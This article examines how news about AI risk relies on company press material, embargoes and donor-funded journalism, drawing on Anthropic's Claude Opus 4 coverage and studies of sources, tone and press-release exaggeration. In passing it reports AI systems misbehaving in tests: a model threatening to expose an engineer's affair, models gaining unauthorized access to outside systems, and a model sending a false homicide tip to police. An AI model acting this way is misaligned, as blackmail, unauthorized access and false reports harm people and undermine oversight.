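# News coverage of AI risk: reliance on company press material and on funders with a stake in the debate

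## How claims about AI risk reach the news

AI risk means possible harm from AI systems, ranging from fraud and bias today to loss of human control or human extinction. Much of the news about it starts with the companies that build the systems. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their own models for dangerous abilities and issue the results as press material, which includes press releases, blog posts, briefings for reporters, and system cards (documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and known risks). Other stories start with researchers and advocates, and some come from reporters whose pay depends on foundations with a declared view of the danger. Critics complain that relying on company material or on such funding gives readers an interested party's account under a news organization's name.

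Company material drove several of the largest AI risk stories of late 2026, including three about models the public could not try. On September 28, AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reported that a model named Astra 6.1 had fallen short of safety standards in OpenAI's internal tests. Two days later, AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) covered Google's decision to keep Gemini 4 Argon from the general public. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. Lisa Eadicicco based her CNN story, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), on the essay, and Scripps News and a San Diego television station carried the story the same day.

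### From a company test to a headline

In May 2025, news outlets reported that a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, might help a novice make a biological weapon.

The claim began with a trial that Anthropic described in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A control group had only the internet, while other participants also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, give or take 13 points, and the Opus 4 group averaged 63%, with the same margin. Anthropic reported this as an "uplift" of 2.53 times. In its threat analysis, the company had treated an uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable risk and 5 times or more as significant added risk, so the result was just under the lower threshold. Anthropic decided that this was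 too close to rule out the need for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in its voluntary safety policy. Every participant, with or without Claude, also had what the company called critical failures.

Anthropic made nearly all the choices at this stage. It designed the task, set the thresholds and decided what to publish. It withheld some thresholds and results on weapons because it considered them too sensitive, but it shared the complete assessment with outside testing partners.

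Anthropic then published two documents on May 22. The system card ran to about 120 pages, with the trial's scores past page 90. The much shorter blog post gave no scores and did not mention the failures. Its main caveat, near the top, was that Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the new protections and was adopting them as a precaution. Someone who read only the post would have learned of the uncertainty but not the results needed to judge it.

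At least one reporter was briefed before the launch. Billy Perrigo of TIME had interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, earlier in May, and Kaplan decided what to disclose to a reporter the company had selected. Companies usually give such early access under an embargo, meaning that the reporter promises not to publish before a time the company sets. Readers rarely see an embargo at work, but this one became visible when TIME put its story online on the morning of the launch and quickly took it down, as VentureBeat reported. Somebody copied the full text to the app NewsBreak, where it also disappeared. The trade site Talking Biz News passed the item on to business journalists. The freelance reporter Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, noticed that the story carried a 6:45 a.m. Pacific timestamp and came back at 9:45, and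 inferred that someone had mixed up time zones.

TIME labeled Perrigo's story, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "Exclusive." It opened with the possibility that the newest models could help would-be terrorists make bioweapons. Perrigo quoted Kaplan on synthesizing "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu" and included his caveat that "we can't rule it out." He also told readers that Anthropic alone judges whether it is following its own policy. But the reporter and editors now decided what to leave out, and the story gave no group sizes, scores or critical failures. It summed up the trial in Kaplan's phrase, a "significantly greater" level of performance.

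Other outlets then covered the announcement in different ways. The Dallas–Fort Worth station NBC DFW ran a version based on the blog post and kept the caveat. Megan Crouse (2025) covered it for TechRepublic in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, a headline that reads like Anthropic marketing. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail and Create Biological Weapons* combined Kaplan's remarks to TIME with an unrelated test in which the model had threatened to expose an engineer's affair. Debbie Coffey's *Anthropic's new AI makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons* drew on a newsletter by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that had quoted TIME. Its headline replaced "might" with a statement of fact, which went further than anything Anthropic had written.

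### Why newsrooms take the material

An information subsidy is ready-made material that lowers a newsroom's cost of producing a story and so makes the story more likely to run. The standard term comes from the communication scholar Oscar Gandy's *Beyond Agenda Setting: Information Subsidies and Public Policy* (1982). Gandy treated these subsidies as a form of influence, since whoever controls what others can easily find out has some control over what they do. A system card with charts, a quotable scientist and a launch date is a large subsidy, because a reporter would need weeks to find out the same things independently, if it were possible at all.

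An information subsidy, such as a news release, improves the odds of coverage without guaranteeing it. *Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News* reports that less than a quarter of the news releases and similar material an Indianapolis television station received over four weeks in 1987 passed the first round of selection. Producers and assignment editors kept items from nonprofits and interest groups most often and items from government and business least often. The study covered only one station, long before online news, so it is weak evidence of how editors treat a famous AI company now. It does show that advocacy groups can also get their material through initial selection, sometimes more often than businesses do.

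The pressure to publish quickly makes the offer harder to turn down. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, said that a story can suffer from being even a day late, and that newsrooms under financial pressure struggle to pay for deeper work. Porto thinks coverage lacks follow-up on whether the product worked and what it changed. By the time anyone could answer those questions, reporters have moved on to the next launch. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic added that journalists flock to the same subject because, when it fills their social media feeds, it looks like the subject everyone is discussing.

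An embargo relieves some of this pressure. A reporter with a few days' notice can read a long document and call an outside biologist, while a competitor without early access starts reading on launch day. But the company decides when the coverage can run and which reporters get early access. Interviews work in a similar way. Sharon Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, quoted an Anthropic product lead who had spoken to Fortune before the Opus 4 launch. Access can influence a reporter even if nobody threatens to withdraw it, because the reporter will want another interview at the next launch.

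Safety groups also give out exclusives. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio and two universities shared a study exclusively with TIME. In the same month as the Opus 4 launch, the magazine published Andrew Chow's *New Lab Partner* (2025), which reported the study's claim that AI models outperform PhD-level virologists at solving problems in wet labs, where scientists handle biological material.

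### Why the claims are hard to check

Reporters can seldom check a company's claims about AI risk for themselves, because the company often holds the only copy of the relevant model, runs the test and writes the report. The bioweapons trial used a version of Claude without safeguards, which no customer could obtain, and Anthropic does not publish the results of the nuclear-risk tests it runs with the US Department of Energy. When a company cancels a release, as OpenAI did with Astra 6.1, outsiders may never get to test the model.

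In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi traces system cards back to the "model card," a short technical note on a model's intended uses and limits. Companies now have to use system cards to explain a major release to regulators, journalists and the public at once, so the companies are presenting themselves as well as their evidence.

Even when a company admits a failure, news coverage can depend on the company's own account. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on models that gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic itself reviewed the tests and attributed the problem to a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

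A case from October 2026 went differently because the police also had records. Anthropic disclosed that a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) drew on the police before the company's report came out. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reported that the police searched their files, found the tip and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached investigators. The Winnipeg Free Press ran the same wire text, by Mae Anderson (2026), as *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, so one reporter's call to the police also informed readers in another country. The check was limited, though, because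 the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them, and the only explanation of why the model sent it came from Anthropic.

Outside researchers can sometimes test the broader claim, but they need time. In February 2026, nine months after the Opus 4 headlines, Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. This supports the idea that the models help beginners with work on a computer, but it doesn't show whether they help in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes earlier hands-on studies as rare and mostly either brief or limited to ten people or fewer.

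### Two opposed charges

Critics of AI coverage make two accusations that point in opposite directions.

Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute at Oxford, reviewed the research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He concluded that industry sources tend to lead the coverage, which often takes claims about the technology at face value. In the institute's 2018 study of British coverage, for instance, a third of the sources came from industry. Nielsen also found that the general tone was positive.

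Critics also accuse reporters of passing on the fears of a particular group of donors. Effective altruism is a movement that directs giving by estimated impact, and many of its donors treat AI catastrophe as a priority. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Critics say that such donors support the researchers who study catastrophe, the groups that campaign about it and, through grants to newsrooms, some of the journalists who cover it. Readers may then encounter one school of thought repeatedly and mistake it for a consensus. The independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work Nielsen cites, uses the phrase "AI panic" for journalism that emphasizes possible extinction and draws attention away from discrimination, inequality and environmental costs. This criticism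 could be right even if donors had no influence on the coverage, so the claim that they did needs separate evidence.

AI companies can gain from frightening stories as well as hopeful ones, because a model that could help build a weapon is also a very capable model. The Trump administration's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in 2025, and 404 Media noted that many of the industry's fiercest critics would agree that such warnings are self-serving, because they make the companies seem more valuable and powerful. A story about danger can also advertise a company's caution, as the TechRepublic headline did. AI companies have made gifts to newsrooms too, so the question of who pays for coverage applies to them as well as to safety-minded donors.

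The people who issue warnings about AI risk may simply believe them. In February 2025, members of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities were at a conference when they got worrying results from a bioweapons trial. They ran back to their hotel room and turned a bed on its side to use as a desk, according to Hvylya's retelling of a TIME investigation. Anthropic then held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days. The story flatters the company, but a ten-day delay is a real disadvantage in a race among competitors, and a publicity stunt would not have required it.

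Frightening stories can also hurt the company they come from. After the Opus 4 launch, Goldman described a backlash on social media from people who said the published tests made them distrust the model and Anthropic. Goldman worried that other companies would respond by disclosing less. In remarks that Simon Willison (2026) posted in August, Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the public's dislike of AI and blamed a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry. None of this rules out self-interest. A result that frightens an employee can also help the company sell its product, and a sincere donor can still skew what gets reported.

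### Three questions to ask of a story

Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to ask three other questions about any story. Is the claim true? Did an independent source check it, meaning someone with relevant knowledge and no stake in whether people believe it? Did the reporter disclose the interests involved? The answer can be yes to one question and no to another.

The TIME story on Opus 4 matched the company's documents in its more cautious claim, that Anthropic could not rule out the risk, but the larger claim about weapons remained uncertain. Deloitte graded the trial, but this was not an independent check because Anthropic had designed the trial and chose which results to release. The story handled disclosure well. Perrigo named Anthropic as the source, gave its revenue and pointed out that it was assessing its own work. Coffey's newsletter had no access to the company to protect,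 yet its headline was less accurate than TIME's.

Lovely's article from the same day shows that a reporter can criticize a company their funder has invested in. Lovely had received money as a reporter in residence from the Omidyar Network, which had also invested in Anthropic, and disclosed both facts in the article. The article criticized Anthropic for releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 without first defining the next level up in the detail it had promised in 2023. Anthropic disputed part of this, and Lovely added its response after publication. Readers who distrusted the funder, the reporter or the company could compare the 2023 and 2025 policies themselves, because Anthropic had left both on its website.

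## Counts of news articles: who is quoted and in what tone

The Opus 4 stories show only how a handful of reporters handled one announcement. To learn how the press usually behaves, researchers use content analysis, in which they systematically code many articles for features such as topic, tone and the sources quoted. This can test part of each charge by measuring whether industry voices dominate the coverage and whether the coverage is as gloomy as critics of safety-minded donors believe.

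For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, an early American study, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) searched newspaper databases for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and found 2,485 articles published in five US dailies between January 2009 and September 2018. They drew a random sample of 399, in proportion to the output of each paper and each year. Three graduate students coded each article's main topic, the kinds of people it cited, the benefits and risks it mentioned, and its overall tone. Agreement among the students, checked on 40 of the articles, averaged 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The New York Times had published 1,475 of the 2,485 articles, so the results reflect that paper's coverage more than that of the other four.

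A coder can see that an article quotes an OpenAI executive, but not whether the reporter tried to disprove the executive's claims. Nor can the coder see whether a press release, an editor's request or a rival's scoop led to the story. An exposé that prints a company's denial also raises the industry's share of quotations, even though the article criticizes the company. A high industry share is consistent with reporters copying company press releases, but only a comparison of those releases with finished stories can show whether they did.

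### Who gets quoted

The best-known figures come from *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which coded 760 articles from eight months of coverage in six mainstream UK outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles had an industry product, initiative or announcement as their "peg", the reason for running the story at that time. Industry accounted for 33% of the distinct sources and academics for about 17%. The figure for pegs may matter more than those for sources, because the peg is the closest a content analysis can get to why an editor wanted the story.

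Some of the academics who appear in AI coverage have industry ties themselves. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a Reuters Institute study by the same research group, tracked mentions of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States across 114 news outlets from September 1980 to September 2019. Forty-nine of the 300 had an industry affiliation, and they received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the scholarly citations. Ten people in each country accounted for at least 70% of that country's mentions, while more than half of the 300 had none. The study found no statistically significant relation between how often other scholars cited an academic and how often the press mentioned them.

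Company publicity departments may have put those names in the news, but some of the 49 may have been well known to reporters before any company hired them. Technology companies recruit famous academics and often let them keep a university post. One British journalist told the researchers that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind," Google's AI laboratory. Either way, a source with the title "professor" isn't necessarily independent.

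Journalists supplied most of the interpretations of AI in the articles studied for *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025). The articles were published between November 14, 2020 and November 17, 2022 in one quality paper and one tabloid from each of four countries (Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States). Eleven trained coders found an interpretation of AI in 1,588 of them. Journalists supplied 62.6% of these interpretations, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Without the journalists, the business share is a little over a third, close to the British figure for sources. The coders would have credited a view to the reporter even if the reporter had picked it up at a company briefing.

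The highest share for industry comes from Barakat (2024), *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, which examined New York Times articles from January through March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, as did 61% of the people mentioned. Civil society organizations accounted for 3.5% of those mentioned. Barakat, a researcher at a public interest firm called The Maybe, also found that the Times called people from the industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert." Her article doesn't give the number of stories behind these percentages. Many AI stories are about companies, and a fair reporter has to quote their executives, so some of the 67% would be there even in very skeptical coverage.

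Each of these studies counted something different, so together they don't show that industry's share doubled between 2018 and 2024.

| Study | Coverage | What the researchers counted | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Six UK outlets, eight months | Distinct sources | 33% |
| Chuan and colleagues | Five US papers, 2009–2018 | Articles citing at least one business source | 64.7% |
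| Zai and colleagues | Eight papers in four countries, 2020–2022 | Interpretations of AI, including the journalists' own | 13.4% |
| Barakat | New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% |

In the American count, an article that quotes one executive and nine critics falls in the same category as one that quotes only the executive, because both have a business source. In a count of sources, industry would account for one of the first article's ten sources.

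### Sources and tone

News coverage of AI was mostly optimistic for a long time, as one would expect if companies shaped it. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) used crowdsourced raters to judge 30 years of New York Times articles and found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. Chuan and colleagues coded a more balanced sample, in which 52.9% of articles mentioned benefits and 47.6% mentioned risks. But of the 143 articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 mentioned only risks.

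*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that sources and tone are correlated. The study covers 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Coders recorded whether each article gave more prominence to benefits or costs, and whether the people it cited were "invested" in the AI product under discussion, a term that included both company staff and university researchers describing their own inventions.

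Benefits dominated in 71% of the 52 articles that cited only people with a vested interest, 46% of the 115 that also cited others, and 12% of the 41 that cited nobody with such an interest. Articles that cited only people with a vested interest were also almost four times as likely as those that cited none to include statements that the future would be better than the present. The journalism outlet The Objective raised the finding in *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) as a possible reason why one AI writer learns so little from mainstream news.

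The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that adding a critic to a story would change its tone. The subject may decide both the sources and the tone, since a reporter writing about a biased algorithm calls the people it harmed, while a reporter covering a product launch calls the company. Tone also varied by newspaper, with benefits dominating in 58% of the Wall Street Journal's articles and 29% of the Washington Post's. Costs dominated in 21% of the articles that cited only invested people, a share that was 38% at the New York Times and 7% at the Journal. A close reading of these cost-dominated articles showed that the journalists had voiced their own negative opinions.

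In the year before ChatGPT, favorable coverage in these elite American papers seldom amounted to hype. Vicsek and colleagues found grand promises in only a few of the 208 articles, usually in a sentence or two from someone in the industry. Articles more often described AI as a disappointment. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five raised mass job losses.

### After ChatGPT

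In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage from the six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with coverage from the six months after. They gathered 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. The monthly average in their collection rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

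The team used software to label the situations described in each sentence about AI. A sentence in which artists "warn" against AI images, for example, gets the label "warning." The researchers picked out labels related to danger, including risk, deception, weapons and crime. The share of articles with at least one such label rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it. Part of that increase could be because the average article also mentioned AI a third more often, which gave it more chances to include a danger label. But danger labels also grew as a share of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%, which longer discussions of AI wouldn't explain.

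Two people then read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the sentences from before the launch, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from after it. In other sentences, AI was harmless or was protecting people from something else. Much of the growth came from specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating on exams. The share of sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28% by one reader's count and 30.5% by the other's.

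Newsrooms had reason to cover email scams and student cheating without any donor's encouragement, because a tool that anyone could use had just made both easier. Vague talk of "AI risk" is closer to what the donors' critics complain about, but a count of sentences can't separate the influence of an advocacy group from that of a politician, a worried scientist or an AI company's chief executive. The study found that executives, political leaders and other speakers became more prominent after the launch. It left out paywalled papers such as the New York Times, which publish much of the specialist reporting.

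The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of patterns of argument in AI coverage by the Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen found less hype than critics had assumed. Reporters were fascinated by systems like ChatGPT but also wrote about conflicts among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and all three papers compared AI with nuclear weapons or the climate. The papers shared a belief that AI's arrival was unavoidable, even if nobody knew where it would lead.

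Magalhães argued that this belief serves large technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. How much space those people deserve is a matter of opinion, but the first point exposes a weakness in every count of positive and negative articles. A story in which AI will certainly transform the world and may wreck it counts as negative, even though it repeats the industry's main claim about the power of its products. A rise in negative articles therefore does not necessarily mean that coverage has become more independent.

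### Which dangers the press covers

The charge against donors mainly concerns the risk that AI will cause human extinction or escape human control. If such fears dominated the news, they should be easy to find in news articles.

News articles that mention existential risk from AI are fairly rare. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by 168 outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported harms and sort the harms by type. Of the 16,312 articles with at least one harm, 50.6% covered societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% and environmental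 harm in 1.86%. About 1,180 articles therefore mentioned existential risk, less than 3% of all the articles collected.

Right-biased outlets raised existential risk somewhat more often than left-biased ones, 9.1% against 6.8%. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share of any region, at 9.0% each.

These figures are rough. The researchers compared GPT-4o's sorting with that of human coders, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses a harm or reports one that isn't there. The model averaged only 0.60 across all the categories, so the researchers reported just the six in which it had found at least 70% of the cases that humans found, including existential risk. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had located, often because of paywalls. Extinction might get more coverage in the subscription papers that officials read. Still, its true share would have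 to be several times higher for it to be the main theme of AI coverage.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covers the same period in six countries but uses different categories. GPT-4o did much better at sorting articles into these, with a score of 0.90. Among US articles that reported some harm, 20.0% dealt with the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Only Israel had a higher share, 21.4%. The largest US categories were socioeconomic and environmental harms, at 37.3%, and deliberate misuse, at 31.1%. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but 25.1% of the Israeli ones, and the share for misuse was highest in Australia, at 38.6%.

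The 20% for system safety counts stories about unreliable AI systems together with stories about AI catastrophe, so it is not the share about catastrophe alone. Left-biased US outlets mostly covered unreliability, such as how easily people can break ChatGPT's guardrails, while right-biased outlets concentrated on the chance that AI will gain dangerous abilities and cause mass harm or extinction.

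There are similar differences within other categories. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of the harm stories in right-biased outlets and 24.9% of those in left-biased outlets. The right-biased outlets covered AI systems that they considered unfair to conservatives, and Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of color. The left-biased outlets covered mortgage algorithms that discriminate against applicants of color, and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

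In the 2009–2018 sample, Chuan and colleagues had coders rate how specifically each article discussed a risk. Articles' discussions of job losses, privacy and misuse scored relatively high, while those of threats to human existence scored low.

Later studies of the elite papers also find that they cover extinction alongside other worries. The Virginia Tech thesis *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025) analyzed 300 randomly selected articles, 100 each from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. The five main fears in them were existential risk, disinformation, job displacement, biased algorithms and environmental costs. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined the Times and the Journal and found that they discussed societal and economic effects the most.

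### Is the gloom about AI?

American coverage of AI is more negative than coverage in several other parts of the world. Funding from donors could explain the difference, but a simpler explanation is that North American news is negative about most things.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) aimed to separate concern about AI from general negativity. They searched 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles published from January 1, 2022 to September 9, 2024 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence." The language model GPT-4o helped them find the 8,924 that were really about AI. For comparison, they drew 1,000 articles per region from the rest, which mentioned AI only in passing or matched the search by accident (stories about Air India, for example). GPT-4o and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then rated each article's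 tone and wrote down its moral, the lesson a reader might take from it.

North American articles about AI had a 33.1% predicted probability of being negative, versus 40.8% for the comparison articles from the same papers. In the other regions, the probability ranged from 12.8% to 14.7% for AI articles and from 14.9% to 24.5% for comparison articles. North American papers were therefore much more negative than the others, but less negative in articles about AI than in articles about other subjects.

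North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to have a cautionary moral, which Piper and Pearman defined as one whose keywords included terms such as "risk," "privacy" or "accountability." After they adjusted for how negative the articles were, the gap shrank to 5.0 points, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. They concluded that the cautious tone is largely part of a broader regional habit of negative storytelling.

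If that is right, it weakens an argument that critics of the donors might make, that the negative tone of AI coverage shows the influence of money. American papers are negative about other subjects too, and no AI safety foundation pays them to be. If donors had made AI coverage in particular more negative, one would expect AI stories to be more negative than other stories, but they were less so.

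But the evidence for the rival explanation is weaker than those numbers make it look. The comparison articles all came from a search for "AI," so they aren't a fair sample of the news. More seriously, the language models were told to rate how each story portrayed AI, even when the story was about something else. The 40.8% may partly reflect unflattering remarks about AI in articles on other subjects, so it doesn't measure how negative the papers are in general. A better test would have the models rate the tone of ordinary stories, such as those about schools or oil prices, using instructions that don't mention AI.

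The drop from 15.1 points to 5.0 has a different problem. An article that portrays AI badly will usually have a cautionary moral, so adjusting for one removes much of the difference in the other, whatever caused them. If donors had made American coverage more negative, both its tone and its morals would have changed, and the same adjustment would have hidden most of the donors' effect. Piper and Pearman say that their analysis can't establish a causal path.

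The outlets from outside North America include China Daily, which the Chinese state owns, and the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, a company that develops AI models. Some of the difference in tone between regions may therefore reflect unusually positive coverage outside North America rather than unusually negative coverage within it.

General negativity is still the simpler explanation for the overall tone. It requires no cause specific to AI, and it fits the wide range of articles with cautionary morals, which includes articles about biased hiring software as well as extinction. But money could affect more than tone. A grant might lead a newsroom to cover extinction instead of fraud, or to call one think tank instead of another, without making the average article more negative. Detecting such effects requires reading what funded reporters wrote, as the Washington Examiner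 did when it reviewed articles by journalists on donor-backed fellowships.

The data also end in September 2024, so they can't show whether the tone changed when AI companies began announcing that their own models were too dangerous to release, or what newsrooms did with any grants they received after that date.

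## Press releases compared with the stories written from them

Finding out whether reporters repeat press releases or challenge them requires comparing each story with the release and with the research that both describe. The most thorough comparisons cover health news, where universities announce their own findings to reporters who have little time to check them.

### Where exaggeration starts

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) draws on 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. The team, based mainly at Cardiff University, found the journal article behind each release and any resulting stories in the national press, 668 in all. Coders then rated the same claim in the article, the release and the news stories. If, for example, an article reported a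 correlation between stress and drinking wine and a newspaper announced that wine causes stress, the coders could tell from the press release whether the university or the newsroom had made the change.

The researchers looked for advice to readers that went further than the journal article's, causal claims about studies that found only a correlation, and conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-level scale. Saying that wine "is associated with" cancer ranked near the bottom, saying it "might increase" the risk ranked higher, and saying it "increases" the risk ranked at the top. A release or story counted as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher than anything in the journal article's abstract or discussion. Each set of documents took three to four hours to code.

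Among the releases that the coders could assess for each problem, 40% exaggerated advice, 33% exaggerated a causal claim and 36% exaggerated what the research meant for humans. When a release exaggerated advice, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when the release did not. The figures were 81% and 18% for causal claims, and 86% and 10% for conclusions about humans.

Reporters also exaggerated when the press release had not. In the causal analysis, 92 stories followed exaggerated releases and 169 followed releases that had kept to the journal article. The rates above imply about 75 exaggerated stories in the first group and 30 in the second, so newsrooms introduced the exaggeration in roughly three of every ten exaggerated stories, and it was already in the university's release in the other seven. Scientists usually approve such releases before universities send them out, so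 Sumner and colleagues put most of the responsibility on the scientists.

The team used the journal article as a baseline but didn't assume it was right. If an article overstated its results and the press release and newspaper repeated them faithfully, the coders recorded no exaggeration, so the true rates are probably higher.

### What an odds ratio of 20 means

Sumner and colleagues summarized the causal result as an odds ratio of 20. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of an exaggerated story were 0.81 divided by 0.19, or about 4.3, after an exaggerated release, and 0.18 divided by 0.82, or about 0.22, after a release that kept to the article. The ratio of the two is about 19, and the unrounded data give 20.

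Exaggeration was 4.5 times as common after an exaggerated release (81% compared with 18%), not 20 times as common. Odds ratios are much larger than ratios of percentages when the event is frequent. The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 51, although even the low end is a strong association.

The association could be that strong even if the releases did not cause the exaggeration in the news. Some journal articles may be easy to misread in a particular way, so that a press officer and a reporter would make the same mistake independently. Matt Shipman, a press officer at North Carolina State University, told National Geographic that the exaggeration could also begin with the researcher. A scientist who oversells a finding to the press office may also oversell it to a reporter.

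Many stories contained quotations copied from the releases, which is good evidence that reporters used them. The releases therefore probably had some effect on the stories, but the quotations don't show how large it was. A better test is to alter the releases and see how the coverage changes, and the Cardiff group later ran a randomized trial of this kind.

### Repeating the study

The same group applied its method to 534 releases from leading journals, including the Lancet, the BMJ, Science and Nature, in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016). Exaggeration was less common than in the university releases, at 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims. Scientists usually have less say over a journal's press release than over their own university's, so this result counts against the idea that they restrain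 overexcited press officers.

A third study, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019), used releases from the same 20 universities, dating from the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every document. The study again found a strong link between exaggeration in releases and in news stories for causal claims and for conclusions about humans, but none for advice.

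| Source of the releases | Type of claim | News exaggerated when the release did | News exaggerated when the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK universities, 2011 | Advice | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| UK universities, 2011 | Cause | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| UK universities, 2011 | Relevance to humans | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
| Journals, 2011 | Cause | 80% | 26% | 10.9 |
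| UK universities, 2014–2015 | Advice | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| UK universities, 2014–2015 | Cause | 82% | 16% | 23.7 |
| UK universities, 2014–2015 | Relevance to humans | 72% | 9% | 26.5 |

The result for advice may reflect the way exaggeration was measured more than the news itself. Press officers and reporters often add sensible advice that a journal article has no reason to give. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, for example, they may warn people not to overindulge. The coders had to count such a warning as exaggeration, although the method was meant to catch advice to eat more chocolate.

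The share of press releases that exaggerated conclusions about humans also fell, from 36% in 2011 to 21%. From May 2014, most of the universities signed an agreement to be open about animal research, which included a promise to mention the animals in press releases. Bratton and colleagues think this probably explains the drop.

The British studies found little sign that exaggerated press releases get more news coverage, though universities and journals might accept some exaggeration in the hope that they do. In 2011, 57% of university releases with exaggerated causal claims got at least one story, compared with 50% of the others. The difference could easily be chance, although the data can't exclude an advantage of as much as 22 percentage points. Among journal releases, 34% of those with exaggerated advice got coverage, compared with 53% of the rest. A Dutch study of 129 university releases,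 which Bratton and colleagues summarize, instead found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, with a confidence interval that only just excludes no effect (1.02 to 2.04).

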